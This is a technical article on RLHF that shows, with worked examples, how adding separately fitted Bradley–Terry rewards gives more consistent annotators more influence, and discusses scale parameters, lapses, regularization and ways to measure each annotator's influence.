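# How annotator consistency becomes voting weight when preference rewards are summed

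## Pairwise choices, fitted rewards and the step of adding them up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. A developer shows annotators two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer then fits a reward model, a function that scores any response, to many such choices and trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Standard practice is to fit one reward to all the annotators' choices together. Some researchers now fit a separate reward to each annotator's choices, and the simplest way to combine these rewards into a single training objective is to add them up.

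Adding up the annotators' rewards unintentionally gives more influence over the model's behavior to those who choose more consistently. The more consistent an annotator's choices are, the larger the gaps in their fitted reward between the responses they like and those they don't, and larger gaps count for more in the sum.

### The Bradley–Terry model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives a typical item of comparison data. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replies "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The data record only which response won, not how much better it was.

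The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. A book with the same title as the survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts from a positive "strength" p for each response. A judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as p = exp(r), where r can be any number, gives the form that reward models use:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

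The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Solving for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

which is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A.

Suppose three annotators compare the same two responses many times. Annotator 1 picks A over B 95% of the time, while annotators 2 and 3 each pick B 75% of the time. Annotator 1's odds for A are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, so annotator 1's reward puts A above B by ln 19, or 2.94. The other two favour B at 3 to 1, so each of their rewards puts B above A by ln 3, or 1.10. The reward difference changes faster as the choice rate approaches 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 75% adds 1.10, and going from 75% to 95% adds another 1.85. Differences also add along a chain. If someone picks A over B at 3 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, the model predicts A over C at 9 to 1, a difference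 of 2.20.

In practice, developers find the scores that make the observed choices most probable (maximum likelihood). For a single pair, the fitted difference in scores is the log of the odds. If an annotator picks A over B in k of n comparisons, the log-likelihood of a score difference d is k ln σ(d) + (n − k) ln(1 − σ(d)), where σ is the logistic function. The slope of the log-likelihood is k − nσ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = k/n, so 95 choices out of 100 give d = 2.94. With thousands of prompts, the scores usually come from a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. This reward model can also score responses that no annotator ever saw.

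The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons can determine a reward only up to an added constant, as Liu and colleagues point out.

### Utility, noise and the fitted reward

Annotator 1 evidently likes A better but picks B one time in twenty, which is usually explained with a random-utility model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) sets out this model. Annotator i values each response at some utility u_i. At each comparison, a random error is added to each of the two utilities, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale τ, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. The probability of choosing A is then exactly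 the Bradley–Terry formula, with the utility difference divided by τ in place of the reward difference. When τ is large, the errors tend to be large and choices are close to a coin toss.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, writes the same formula but multiplies by β, the "rationality parameter", where Dong and colleagues divide by τ. Freedman grants that the formula misses some nuances of how people decide, but it does reflect the fact that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

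Dong and colleagues give every annotator the same τ and then set it to 1. Freedman likewise sets β to 1 for everyone when fitting rewards. This is convenient, and it does no harm as long as everyone is equally noisy. To allow for people who are not, write b_i for annotator i's consistency parameter, equal to 1/τ with a τ of their own. A high b_i means little noise:

P_i(A over B) = σ( b_i [u_i(A) − u_i(B)] )

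If we fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward r_i to this annotator's choices, with no b in the formula, then given enough data and a flexible enough model we get r_i = b_i u_i plus a constant. The choices depend only on the product b_i u_i, so we cannot tell from them whether annotator 1's 2.94 comes from strong preferences or from consistent choices.

### One reward for everyone, or one each

The standard reward model pools annotators' choices without distinguishing who made each one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that conflicting answers are noisy observations of one shared truth. This seems reasonable for a factual question, such as who is president of South Africa, but it works less well where people want different things. In an example from *How Many Repeated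 Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), one user wants concise responses for some tasks and detailed explanations for others, while another wants the reverse. Neither is mistaken, but a single Bradley–Terry fit treats their disagreement as noise around an agreed ranking. The pooled fit also doesn't generally recover the average of people's utilities, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias show in *The Sign Estimator* (2025).

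This has led to interest in fitting rewards separately. The most direct version appears in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), which runs the standard fit once per user, on that user's comparisons alone, and keeps the results as a "reward model bank". Getting enough data from each person is difficult. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* cites a dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each, which is too few to learn a person's tastes without also using other people's choices.

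Low-rank reward models do this borrowing, and Freedman builds on several from 2024 to 2026. In LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer learns a small number K of basic reward functions from everyone's data. Each annotator's reward is a weighted combination of these functions, with K weights specific to that annotator. Adding a new annotator means estimating K numbers. Freedman reports that as few as ten comparisons sufficed in work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025).

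The sharing does not by itself put everyone's reward on one scale. Doubling all of a person's weights doubles every gap in that person's reward, so the fit can still give consistent choosers larger rewards. LoRe limits this effect by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. Freedman relaxes the constraint so that a person can put negative weight on something that others value.

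### Why add

Separate rewards are enough if every user is to have a personal model. Where one model has to serve everybody, somebody must turn N scores for each response into one. Freedman does it by letting the reward models vote on candidate responses. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine the scores themselves. They estimate a reward for each labeller and then apply one of a family of rules with a dial α:

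Agg_α(r_1, …, r_N) = (1/α) ln( (1/N) Σ exp(α r_i) )  for α ≠ 0

Agg_0(r_1, …, r_N) = (1/N) Σ r_i

With α far below zero, the result approaches the lowest of the N rewards, so the least satisfied annotator decides. With α far above zero, it approaches the highest. For two annotators with rewards 0 and 2, the rule gives 0.57 at α = −1, 1 at α = 0 and 1.43 at α = 1. At α = 0 the rule is the plain average, which Park and colleagues call utilitarianism. They defend this family of rules with axioms from social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions. One axiom, symmetry, requires that swapping two annotators' rewards changes nothing. But symmetry applies to the reward numbers, and the average satisfies it whatever units those numbers are in.

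For a fixed group of N annotators, summing and averaging their rewards are practically equivalent. Averaging multiplies the sum by 1/N, which doesn't change the ranking of responses. In RLHF, this factor changes only the reward's weight relative to the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, and developers can adjust the penalty to compensate.

The best-known argument for adding people's utilities is the economist John Harsanyi's theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Karni and Weymark give a modern statement of it in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024). Suppose that each person's preferences over lotteries and society's preferences over them all obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose also that society prefers one lottery to another whenever everyone likes it at least as much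 and someone likes it more. Then, if people's preferences can vary independently, society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights, plus a constant. Aouad and colleagues also require society to treat users symmetrically, which makes the sum unweighted, so they take average utility as the proper target for RLHF.

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding fitted rewards less than it seems to. Aouad and colleagues note that the theorem concerns lotteries, whereas their utilities concern definite outcomes. In expected utility theory, the size of a utility difference comes from the gambles a person would accept, but RLHF annotators face no gambles, and the size of their reward differences comes from how often they choose each response. Karni and Weymark restate an older objection, which Amartya Sen raised and Weymark later formalised. The axioms restrict only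 how a person ranks lotteries, and many utility functions express the same ranking. If a person's well-being follows a different function from the one Harsanyi uses, his weighted sum is not a sum of well-being. Even someone who accepts Harsanyi's kind of utility has to choose a scale for each person, and the theorem's weights depend on that choice.

### Units and zero points

In a dictionary entry, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi says that we cannot add different people's utilities unless we express them all in the same units. The zero point of each person's scale does not matter. In his example, someone with a spare concert ticket can decide which friend should have it by asking who would gain the most enjoyment from going, without needing to know how happy each friend already is.

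Changing the units of one person's utility can change which option has the higher total. Suppose that replacing B with A raises one person's utility by 2 and lowers another's by 3. The total falls by 1, so B wins. Now measure the first person's utility in units half the size, so the gain becomes 4. The total rises by 1 and A wins, though neither person's preferences have changed. Adding 100 to all of one person's utilities doesn't change the winner, because the totals for A and B both rise by 100.

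d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, made the point exact. Replace each person's utility u_i by a_i + c u_i, where everyone may have a different constant a_i but all share one positive factor c. Require that such a change never alter the group's ranking. Require also that the ranking of two options depend only on people's utilities for those two, that it respect unanimous preference, and that it ignore people's names. With three or more options, the only rule that meets all these requirements is the sum of utilities. If each person may have a separate factor c_i as well, and the ranking still must not move, the outcome is Arrow's famous impossibility result: a rule that keeps the conditions on pairs of options and on unanimity has to make one person a dictator. Anyone who adds utilities is therefore relying on a common unit, whether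 they say so or not.

Among the rules of Park and colleagues, only the average gives the same ranking when a different constant is added to each annotator's reward. This is an advantage here because Bradley–Terry rewards come with arbitrary constants. None of their rules keeps the same ranking when each annotator's reward is multiplied by a different factor. Nash's bargaining solution, which Park and colleagues mention, does. It multiplies together each annotator's gain over their own worst option, so doubling one annotator's reward doubles the product for every response and the order stays the same. But the ranking of two responses then depends on each annotator's worst response in the set, and d'Aspremont and Gevers rule out this kind of dependence.

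*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each stakeholder's vector of weights to the same length before averaging their utilities, and states that the averaging requires a common normalization. The usual per-annotator Bradley–Terry fit does not include this normalization.

Each one-unit increase in fitted reward multiplies the odds of a choice by about 2.72 for every annotator, so the rewards are comparable as descriptions of how people choose. Adding them up as utilities also requires one unit to represent the same amount of value for annotators 1, 2 and 3. The question is whether it can when each fitted reward is b_i times u_i.

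## How an annotator's noise sets the size of their fitted reward

An annotator's choices cannot show how much value one unit of their fitted reward stands for. This follows from the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the whole record of an annotator's choices. If comparison k had winner w_k and loser l_k, annotator i's likelihood is

L(b_i, u_i) = Π_k σ( b_i [u_i(w_k) − u_i(l_k)] )

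Multiplying all the utilities by any positive number c and dividing b_i by c leaves L unchanged, because the two changes cancel in each term. This holds whatever the annotator chose and however many comparisons they made. Doubling a person's consistency therefore has the same effect on the data as doubling all their utility gaps.

Suppose A is worth 1 more than B to each of two annotators. One has b = 3 and picks A 95% of the time, since σ(3) = 0.953. The other has b = 1 and picks A 73% of the time. Separate Bradley–Terry fits put A ahead by 3 for the first annotator and by 1 for the second, although the true gap is 1 for both. Two annotators with b = 1 and true gaps of 3 and 1 would pick A at the same rates, and for them the fitted rewards would be right.

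Annotator 1's gap of 2.94 is about 2.7 times the 1.10 of annotators 2 and 3. Annotator 1 has 2.7 times as much at stake if all three are equally consistent, or is 2.7 times as consistent if all three have the same amount at stake. Annotator 1 could even have less at stake than the others, since b = 6 and a utility gap of 0.49 also give 95%.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) face the same ambiguity in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, a study of unreliable crowdworkers. They assume that all workers judge one shared reward and differ only in a competency between −1 and 1, which corresponds to b. To fix the scale, they rescale the rewards to a standard size after each round of fitting and adjust the competencies to compensate. One convention is enough because the workers judge the same reward, so their choices reveal their relative competence. When every annotator has their own utilities,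 each person has a separate free factor, and the choices don't determine how these factors compare.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for normally distributed noise, so it does not depend on the logistic curve. With normal noise, the probability of choosing A depends on the reward difference divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so multiplying both by the same constant leaves the probability unchanged. Bradley–Terry avoids this ambiguity only by fixing the size of the noise in advance, which *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes as a common choice.

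People's fitted rewards can differ greatly in scale in practice. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained a model that infers a user's reward from a few of their choices, and found rewards of "vastly different scales" across users. Their example doesn't quite illustrate this. They note that rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice as well as 50 and 0 do, but both pairs have a gap of 50, so they differ only by the arbitrary constant. Rewards of 10 and 5 would differ from 100 and 50 in scale, and with b set to 1 the two pairs would predict different choice rates.

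### The scale parameter in economics

Economists and marketing researchers have long fitted multinomial logit models to choices among products or travel routes. They call b the scale parameter, and their models reduce to Bradley–Terry when there are only two options. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, Swait and Louviere (1993) warned that the unit of utility in these models is inversely related to the variance of the errors, which few marketing researchers recognized at the time. With Gumbel errors, the standard deviation is about 1.28/b, so halving the standard deviation doubles every fitted coefficient.

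In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose (2012) write the scale as α and a person's tastes as β, and show that choices determine only the product θ = αβ. They criticize newer models that let α and β vary separately from person to person, which some researchers had used to claim that people differ mainly in noise and much less in taste. Hess and Rose argue that these are ordinary models written another way. If a model with a random scale fits better, it does so because the product of two random quantities can have a wider range of distributions than a single one, so the better fit doesn't show whether noise really varies. They allow that data other than the choices may separate scale from taste.

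*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with purchases of efficient appliances. Suppose people's coefficients for rebates and for attractive financing have a correlation of 0.3. Some people may respond strongly to any incentive, which raises the correlation. Others may dislike borrowing and want rebates instead, which lowers it. Some may choose with less noise, which makes both of their coefficients larger and also raises the correlation. The 0.3 is the net effect, and we cannot tell from the choices how much of it comes from noise.

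This scaling matters less to economists than to anyone adding up rewards. Economists often want to know someone's willingness to pay, which is the coefficient on a feature divided by the coefficient on price, so the scale cancels. In the same way, annotator 1's fitted reward can show that they care twice as much about one pair of responses as about another. But a sum combines reward gaps from different annotators, whose scales can differ and don't cancel.

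### What widens or narrows the spread

If annotator 1 cares more, their utilities lie further apart, and so do their fitted rewards. A supporter of summing would want this, but several other things also widen the spread of fitted rewards.

Attention is one influence on an annotator's noise. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models an annotator who needs effort to work out which response is better. The log-odds of a choice are the difference in value that the annotator would find on full reflection, multiplied by an attention factor, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first answer. The more effort the comparison takes, the smaller the factor. If the factor is the same for every pair and there are no such habits, the fitted reward is the value on full reflection times the factor, so halving an annotator's attention factor halves their fitted reward.

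Attention that varies from pair to pair causes a worse problem, because the fitted reward can rank responses in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. The annotator easily notices the difference between B and C but finds A hard to judge. They might, for instance, pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority choice is correct for every pair. But a Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison ranks responses by their total wins, so it puts B first, with an average of 1.28 wins from its two match-ups against 1.20 for A. The model of one b per annotator is therefore an approximation, and dividing an annotator's reward by a constant would not correct this ranking.

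We can test for such cases by adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. If one scalar reward explains the choices, the sum must be zero. Here it is 2.0. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, Xing finds cycles larger than sampling noise would explain. But those votes come from many people, and pooling people with different tastes can also produce cycles, so the votes are weak evidence about any one person's attention.

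Fatigue makes b fall during a session. An annotator with a true gap of 1 who works the first half at b = 3 and the second half at b = 1 picks A 84% of the time overall, which gives a fitted gap of 1.67. This is less than 2, the midpoint of the gaps of 3 and 1 that the two halves would give separately. With a true gap of 3, the fitted gap is 3.72, which is less than three times 1.67. Tiredness in half the session therefore shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

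An annotator's noise can also depend on what they know. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that one annotator may be reliable on some types of prompts and much less so on others. A reward fitted to that person's choices alone would be larger on the subjects they know, so they would have more say on those subjects when rewards are summed. This may be welcome for questions of fact, but it has no obvious justification for matters of taste.

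### Reasons that the reward model leaves out

Much of what looks like noise may come from reasons the model leaves out. Hess and Train define differences in scale between people as differences in how much their choices depend on factors outside the model, relative to factors inside it. Someone who chooses mostly for reasons outside the model gets small coefficients, because their choices look random to the researcher.

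Preference data usually contain too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that a response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with about N/2 comparisons. Reward models must therefore compute scores from features of the text, such as a language model's internal representation of it, and these features leave some things out. Fitting the model becomes a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features.

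Suppose two annotators would each give the same answer every time they saw the same pair. Both care about clarity, which the features capture, and about humour, which the features do not. The difference in humour varies from pair to pair independently of clarity, and its effect on utility follows a logistic distribution with scale 1 for the first annotator and scale 1/3 for the second. When one response is clearer by x, the first annotator picks it with probability σ(x) and the second with probability σ(3x). Neither annotator is noisy and both value clarity equally, but the second's fitted reward is three times as large because the first cares more about humour.

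So the fitted b measures how well the chosen features predict a person's choices, not how consistent the person is. Asking annotators to repeat comparisons would identify careless ones, but not those whose choices the features predict poorly. The problem is probably worse in low-rank reward models, which describe everyone with a few basic reward functions. If those functions match a person's tastes poorly, the person's fitted reward will be small however firm their tastes are, unless a rule about the weights prevents it.

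### Lapses

Sometimes an annotator clicks the wrong button or doesn't read the responses. This differs from ordinary noise because it strikes easy comparisons as often as hard ones. If an annotator answers at random on 10% of items and follows the usual formula on the rest, then

P(A over B) = 0.05 + 0.9 σ( b[u(A) − u(B)] )

This probability cannot exceed 95%, however much better A is, so the reward gap fitted only to the choices on a single pair cannot exceed ln 19, or about 2.94.

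| Gap without lapses (b times the utility gap) | Choice rate with 10% random answers | Fitted gap | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.89 | 89% |
| 2 | 84% | 1.68 | 84% |
| 3 | 91% | 2.28 | 76% |
| 5 | 94% | 2.82 | 56% |
| 10 | 95% | 2.94 | 29% |

Small gaps lose about a tenth of their size, while the largest lose most of it, so no single factor b can describe the effect. Lapses also shrink differences between annotators. Two annotators whose gaps would otherwise be 5 and 10 end up at 2.82 and 2.94. Random answers on even 2% of items cap the fitted gap at 4.60.

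Crowd-BT, an older model for crowdworkers, has this form. As Shejole and colleagues describe it, a worker has some probability of reporting the answer that the Bradley–Terry model would generate, and otherwise reports the opposite answer. At a reliability of 0.95, its formula is exactly the one above, since reversing 5% of answers has the same effect as randomizing 10% of them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) likewise presents a model of flipped labels alongside one that scales the reward difference.

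Annotator 1 might pick A over B 95% of the time because b times u is 2.94 and they never lapse, or because they overwhelmingly prefer A but answer one item in ten at random. Comparisons with other responses would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose annotator 1 also picks B over a third response, C, 95% of the time. Without lapses, the odds multiply to 361 to 1, so they should pick A over C 99.7% of the time. With lapses and very strong preferences, the rate stays at 95%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these three comparisons can't match all three 95% rates. Its best fit has a gap of 2.31 for each step and 4.62 from A to C. So the cap of 2.94 applies to a pair fitted alone, and the total gap across a longer chain of responses can exceed it.

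### Annotators who never contradict themselves

With finite data, some annotators have no fitted reward until the developer adds an assumption. Suppose someone picks A in all of n comparisons. The slope of the log-likelihood is n(1 − σ(d)), which is positive for every gap d. A larger gap always fits better, so there is no finite maximum. Statisticians call this separation. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for Bradley–Terry scores to exist, which is that the graph of comparisons must be strongly connected. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, we must be able to follow the arrows from any response to any other. A perfectly consistent annotator fails this condition because no arrow leads to their favourite.

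Separation is often the norm when each annotator's reward is fitted separately. A reward model built on LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features. If an annotator has labelled a few hundred pairs, and the feature differences between the pairs are linearly independent, some set of weights agrees with every choice they made, including the mistakes. Doubling those weights improves the fit, and so does every further doubling. Low-rank models reduce this risk but don't remove it. With five basic reward functions, unrestricted weights and ten comparisons in general position, there is a 50% chance that some weights perfectly fit the answers of an annotator who tosses a coin for each one.

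Short records also make annotators look more consistent than they are. Annotator 1 has a 60% chance of picking A every time in a set of ten comparisons.

Something other than the choices must then keep the reward finite. A common method is to add half a choice for A and half a choice for B to the annotator's counts. The gap becomes ln[(k + ½)/(n − k + ½)], where k of the n actual choices were for A. Choosing A ten times out of ten gives a gap of 3.04, twenty out of twenty gives 3.71, and a hundred out of a hundred gives 5.30. For an annotator who always chooses A, the gap is ln(2n + 1), which grows by about 0.69 each time the number of labels doubles, so they can gain weight just by answering more questions.

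Stopping the training early also limits the reward. If gradient descent starts from a gap of zero and the annotator always picks A, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps add about 2.3 to the gap. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes how Bradley–Terry training pushes the scores of chosen and rejected responses apart, with no upper bound on the scores.

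Large rewards are also the least certain. If annotator 1 makes 100 comparisons and chooses A up to two more or two fewer times, the fitted gap ranges from 2.59 to 3.48. For annotators 2 and 3, the same change gives a range of only 0.99 to 1.21. This is because a comparison's information is proportional to P(1 − P), which is small when the outcome is nearly certain, as the survey explains in its account of experimental design. With very noisy annotators, the difficulty is instead telling which of two close responses they prefer. Xing shows that this takes a number of labels proportional to 1/b², so halving consistency quadruples the labels needed.

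### Penalties and shared priors

Developers more often control the size of a reward by penalizing large weights. For a single pair, they might subtract λd²/2 from the log-likelihood. The best gap then satisfies k − nσ(d) = λd, which always has a finite solution. The table compares this penalty, at λ = 1, with the half counts.

| Choices for the preferred response | No adjustment | Half a count on each side | Penalty with λ = 1 |
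|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | no finite value | 3.04 | 1.63 |
| 20 of 20 | no finite value | 3.71 | 2.13 |
| 100 of 100 | no finite value | 5.30 | 3.36 |
| 19 of 20 | 2.94 | 2.56 | 1.81 |
| 95 of 100 | 2.94 | 2.85 | 2.51 |
| 15 of 20 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| 75 of 100 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

At equal label counts, the penalty shrinks the reward gaps of consistent annotators more than those of noisy ones. With 20 labels each, the ratio of a 95% annotator's gap to a 75% annotator's falls from 2.7 to 2.1. But with the penalty, every annotator's gap also depends on how many labels they give. An annotator who picks the same response 10 times out of 10 gets a smaller gap than one who picks it 19 times out of 20, and a 95% annotator gets a larger gap by labelling 100 pairs than by labelling 20.

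When the penalty is very strong, all gaps are close to zero, where ln σ(d) is nearly a straight line with slope ½, so the solution is approximately d = (2k − n)/(2λ). The gap is then proportional to the annotator's choices for A minus their choices for B, and doubling the number of labels doubles it if the proportions of choices stay the same. With 100 comparisons each, annotator 1 has a margin of 90 and annotators 2 and 3 have margins of 50, so annotator 1's gap is 1.8 times as large as each of theirs.

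The number of labels matters when the penalty is weighed against the total log-likelihood, as in the figures above. Many implementations instead minimize the average loss per comparison, and developers may choose between the two without thinking about influence. Dividing by n turns the condition into k/n − σ(d) = λd, which depends on the fraction k/n but not on the number of labels. With λ = 0.01, ten out of ten and a hundred out of a hundred both give d = 3.36. Averaging removes the extra influence an annotator gains by answering more questions, but it also treats ten labels and a hundred as equally informative.

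With a shared prior, the developer uses the other annotators to judge which rewards are plausible. In the simplest version, the developer assumes that people's gaps follow a normal distribution around a group mean and pulls each estimate towards that mean. This can change the direction of a gap as well as its size. Suppose that the group prefers A by 2 on average, with a variance of 1, and a new annotator picks B in three comparisons out of four. The most probable gap for this person puts A ahead by 0.50, even though they mostly chose B. After 40 comparisons with the same proportions, it puts B ahead by 0.76. So when an annotator with few labels disagrees with the group, their fitted reward can add to the majority's side.

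Developers can instead apply the prior only to the reward's size, not its direction. *PEBS* (2026) does something similar for ratings from 0 to 100, where some annotators use the whole scale and others only part of it. It estimates an offset and a stretch for each annotator and shrinks those estimates. But ratings are direct evidence of how widely someone uses the scale, while the part of a reward's size that is due to consistency can't be determined from pairwise choices.

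A prior can supply that missing part only by assumption. Suppose a developer assumes that b and the utility gap each vary around 1 on a logarithmic scale, independently and by equal amounts. Given annotator 1's product of 2.94, the most probable value of both b and the utility gap is then 1.72, the square root of 2.94. If the developer instead assumes that the logarithm of b has four times the variance of the logarithm of the utility gap, the estimated utility gap falls to 1.24. Annotator 1's advantage over annotators 2 and 3 drops from 2.7 to 1.6 under the first assumption and to 1.2 under the second. More comparisons would make the 2.94 more precise, but they couldn't determine which assumption is right, because every way of splitting the product has the same likelihood.

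## What summing does with unequal reward sizes, compared with pooling and voting

An annotator's choices cannot separate their consistency from their utilities, but a developer who adds up fitted rewards uses the product of the two anyway. Since r_i equals b_i u_i plus a constant, the summed reward for a response x is

R(x) = Σ r_i(x) = Σ b_i u_i(x) + constant

If everyone's utility counted equally, the total would be Σ u_i(x). So b_i is annotator i's weight, with the same effect as if someone had chosen it deliberately. An annotator with b = 3 has as much influence on the total as three annotators with the same utilities and b = 1.

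In the running example, annotator 1's fitted reward is 2.94 higher for A than for B, while those of annotators 2 and 3 are each 1.10 higher for B. The summed reward is 0.75 higher for A, although two of the three annotators prefer B. If all three are equally consistent, A offers more total utility, because annotator 1 gains more from it than the other two lose combined. If all three instead have the same amount at stake, B offers more total utility, because two annotators gain from it and only one loses.

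We can say more precisely when the weights matter. Write Δu_i for annotator i's utility gap between two responses. Then

average of b_i Δu_i = (average b) × (average Δu) + covariance of b and Δu

If everyone in the running example has one unit at stake, the average b is 1.71 and the average utility gap is −0.33, and their product is −0.57. The covariance adds 0.82 because the one person who prefers A is also the most consistent. The total is 0.25, a third of the summed lead of 0.75.

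In a large group where consistency has nothing to do with what people want, the covariance is close to zero. Summing then ranks responses much as an equal-weight total would, but less precisely. Survey statisticians measure this loss of precision with an effective sample size, (Σ b_i)² / Σ b_i². If 90 annotators have b = 1 and 10 have b = 5, their average is about as precise as one from 58 equally weighted annotators. The larger danger is that consistent people want different things from everyone else, which recruiting more annotators of the same kinds doesn't fix.

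### Adding rewards multiplies odds

Fitted reward gaps are logarithms of odds, so adding the gaps multiplies the odds. For the three annotators, the product is 19 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2.11, and its logarithm is the lead of 0.75.

Averaging the rewards takes the cube root of this product, which gives odds of 1.28 and a 56% probability of A. This is equivalent to geometric opinion pooling, which merges several people's probabilities by taking the geometric mean for each option and then rescaling the results to add up to one. Park and colleagues prove the equivalence for choices among any number of responses, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. Their family of pooling rules also includes the ordinary average of the probabilities, at α = 1. In the running example, that average is 48.3% for A, so B wins.

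Geometric pooling is useful for combining beliefs because it gives the same result whether people update on the same new evidence before or after pooling. But annotator 1's 95% is a frequency of choices, and where people differ in taste there may be no shared fact for them to have beliefs about.

When odds are multiplied, one near-certain person can outweigh any number of others. To beat two people who each pick B 75% of the time, a supporter of A has to pick A more than 90% of the time. That threshold rises to 96.4% against three such opponents, 99.6% against five, and 99.998% against ten.

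Establishing a rate of 99.998% on a single pair would take tens of thousands of comparisons, but a reward model can reach a reward gap that large by extrapolation. Suppose annotator 1 ranks five responses in a chain and picks each over the next 95% of the time. The fitted gap from first to last is 11.8, enough to outweigh ten people who each pick the last over the first 75% of the time. On a single pair, lapses limit an annotator's weight somewhat. Someone who answers 10% of items at random has a fitted gap of at most 2.94, which outweighs two opponents at 75% but not three.

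Summing also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. If annotator 2 picked B 90% of the time instead of 75%, the sum would put B ahead by 0.35. Park and colleagues study labellers who misreport their opinions in this way, though their labellers state probabilities directly. They propose charging each labeller according to how far their report moves the group's result away from everyone else's opinions, which makes honest reporting each labeller's best strategy. They acknowledge that most RLHF projects impose no such charge. Under majority voting, annotator 2 would gain nothing by picking B more often, since only the side they favour counts.

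### From the summed reward to the trained model

The penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, the base model, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Halpern and colleagues give the best trade-off between reward and penalty when the model can take any distribution over responses:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) exp( t R(y) )

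Here π(y) is the probability of writing response y, and t is larger when the penalty is weaker. With the summed reward, annotator 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by 19 to the power t, while annotators 2 and 3 each divide them by 3 to the power t. If the base model writes A and B equally often, the trained model writes A 68% of the time at t = 1 and 98% of the time at t = 5.

The value of t changes how strongly the model favours A but not which annotator prevails. How often the trained model writes A also depends on the base model. If the base model writes B nine times as often as A, the trained model writes A 19% of the time at t = 1 and 82% at t = 5.

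If each annotator had a personal model trained with the same base and the same t, the shared model trained on the average reward would be the geometric mean of those personal models, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. Suppose two annotators' personal models would each write response C 40% of the time, the third's would write it 0.01% of the time, and all three would write response D 10% of the time. The shared model would then write D about four times as often as C. If the developer instead picked one of the three personal models at random for each answer, users would see C 27% of the time and D 10%.

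Because the developer normally uses the same t for every prompt, training also moves the model furthest from the base on prompts where the summed reward gaps are large. For example, an annotator who is especially consistent about code formatting can outweigh the others on prompts where formatting matters, and can also make the model change more on those prompts than elsewhere.

### Measuring who decides

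A developer who keeps the annotators' rewards separate can check how much influence each annotator has. One way is to compute the standard deviation of each annotator's rewards over a reference set of responses, then divide it by the sum of all the annotators' standard deviations. In the running example, annotator 1's share is 57% and the others have 21% each. On a single pair of responses, an annotator whose reward gap is more than half the total size of all the annotators' gaps decides the outcome, whatever the others prefer.

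The covariance of each annotator's reward with the sum, divided by the variance of the sum, gives shares that always add up to one. These shares measure how well the outcome matches each person's preferences, not how much each person influenced it. Annotator 1's share would be 3.9 and the others' would be −1.5 each. A person whose rewards had a tiny spread but agreed with annotator 1's would have a small positive share despite having almost no effect on the result.

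A developer can also check the sum by removing one annotator at a time and counting how many pairs change order. Without annotator 1, B leads by 2.20. Without annotator 2, A's lead grows to 1.85, so only annotator 1's removal changes the winner. This check takes little compute when the rewards come from separate fits, since the developer only has to subtract one set of scores. In a low-rank model, the developer has to refit the shared reward functions to remove a person properly.

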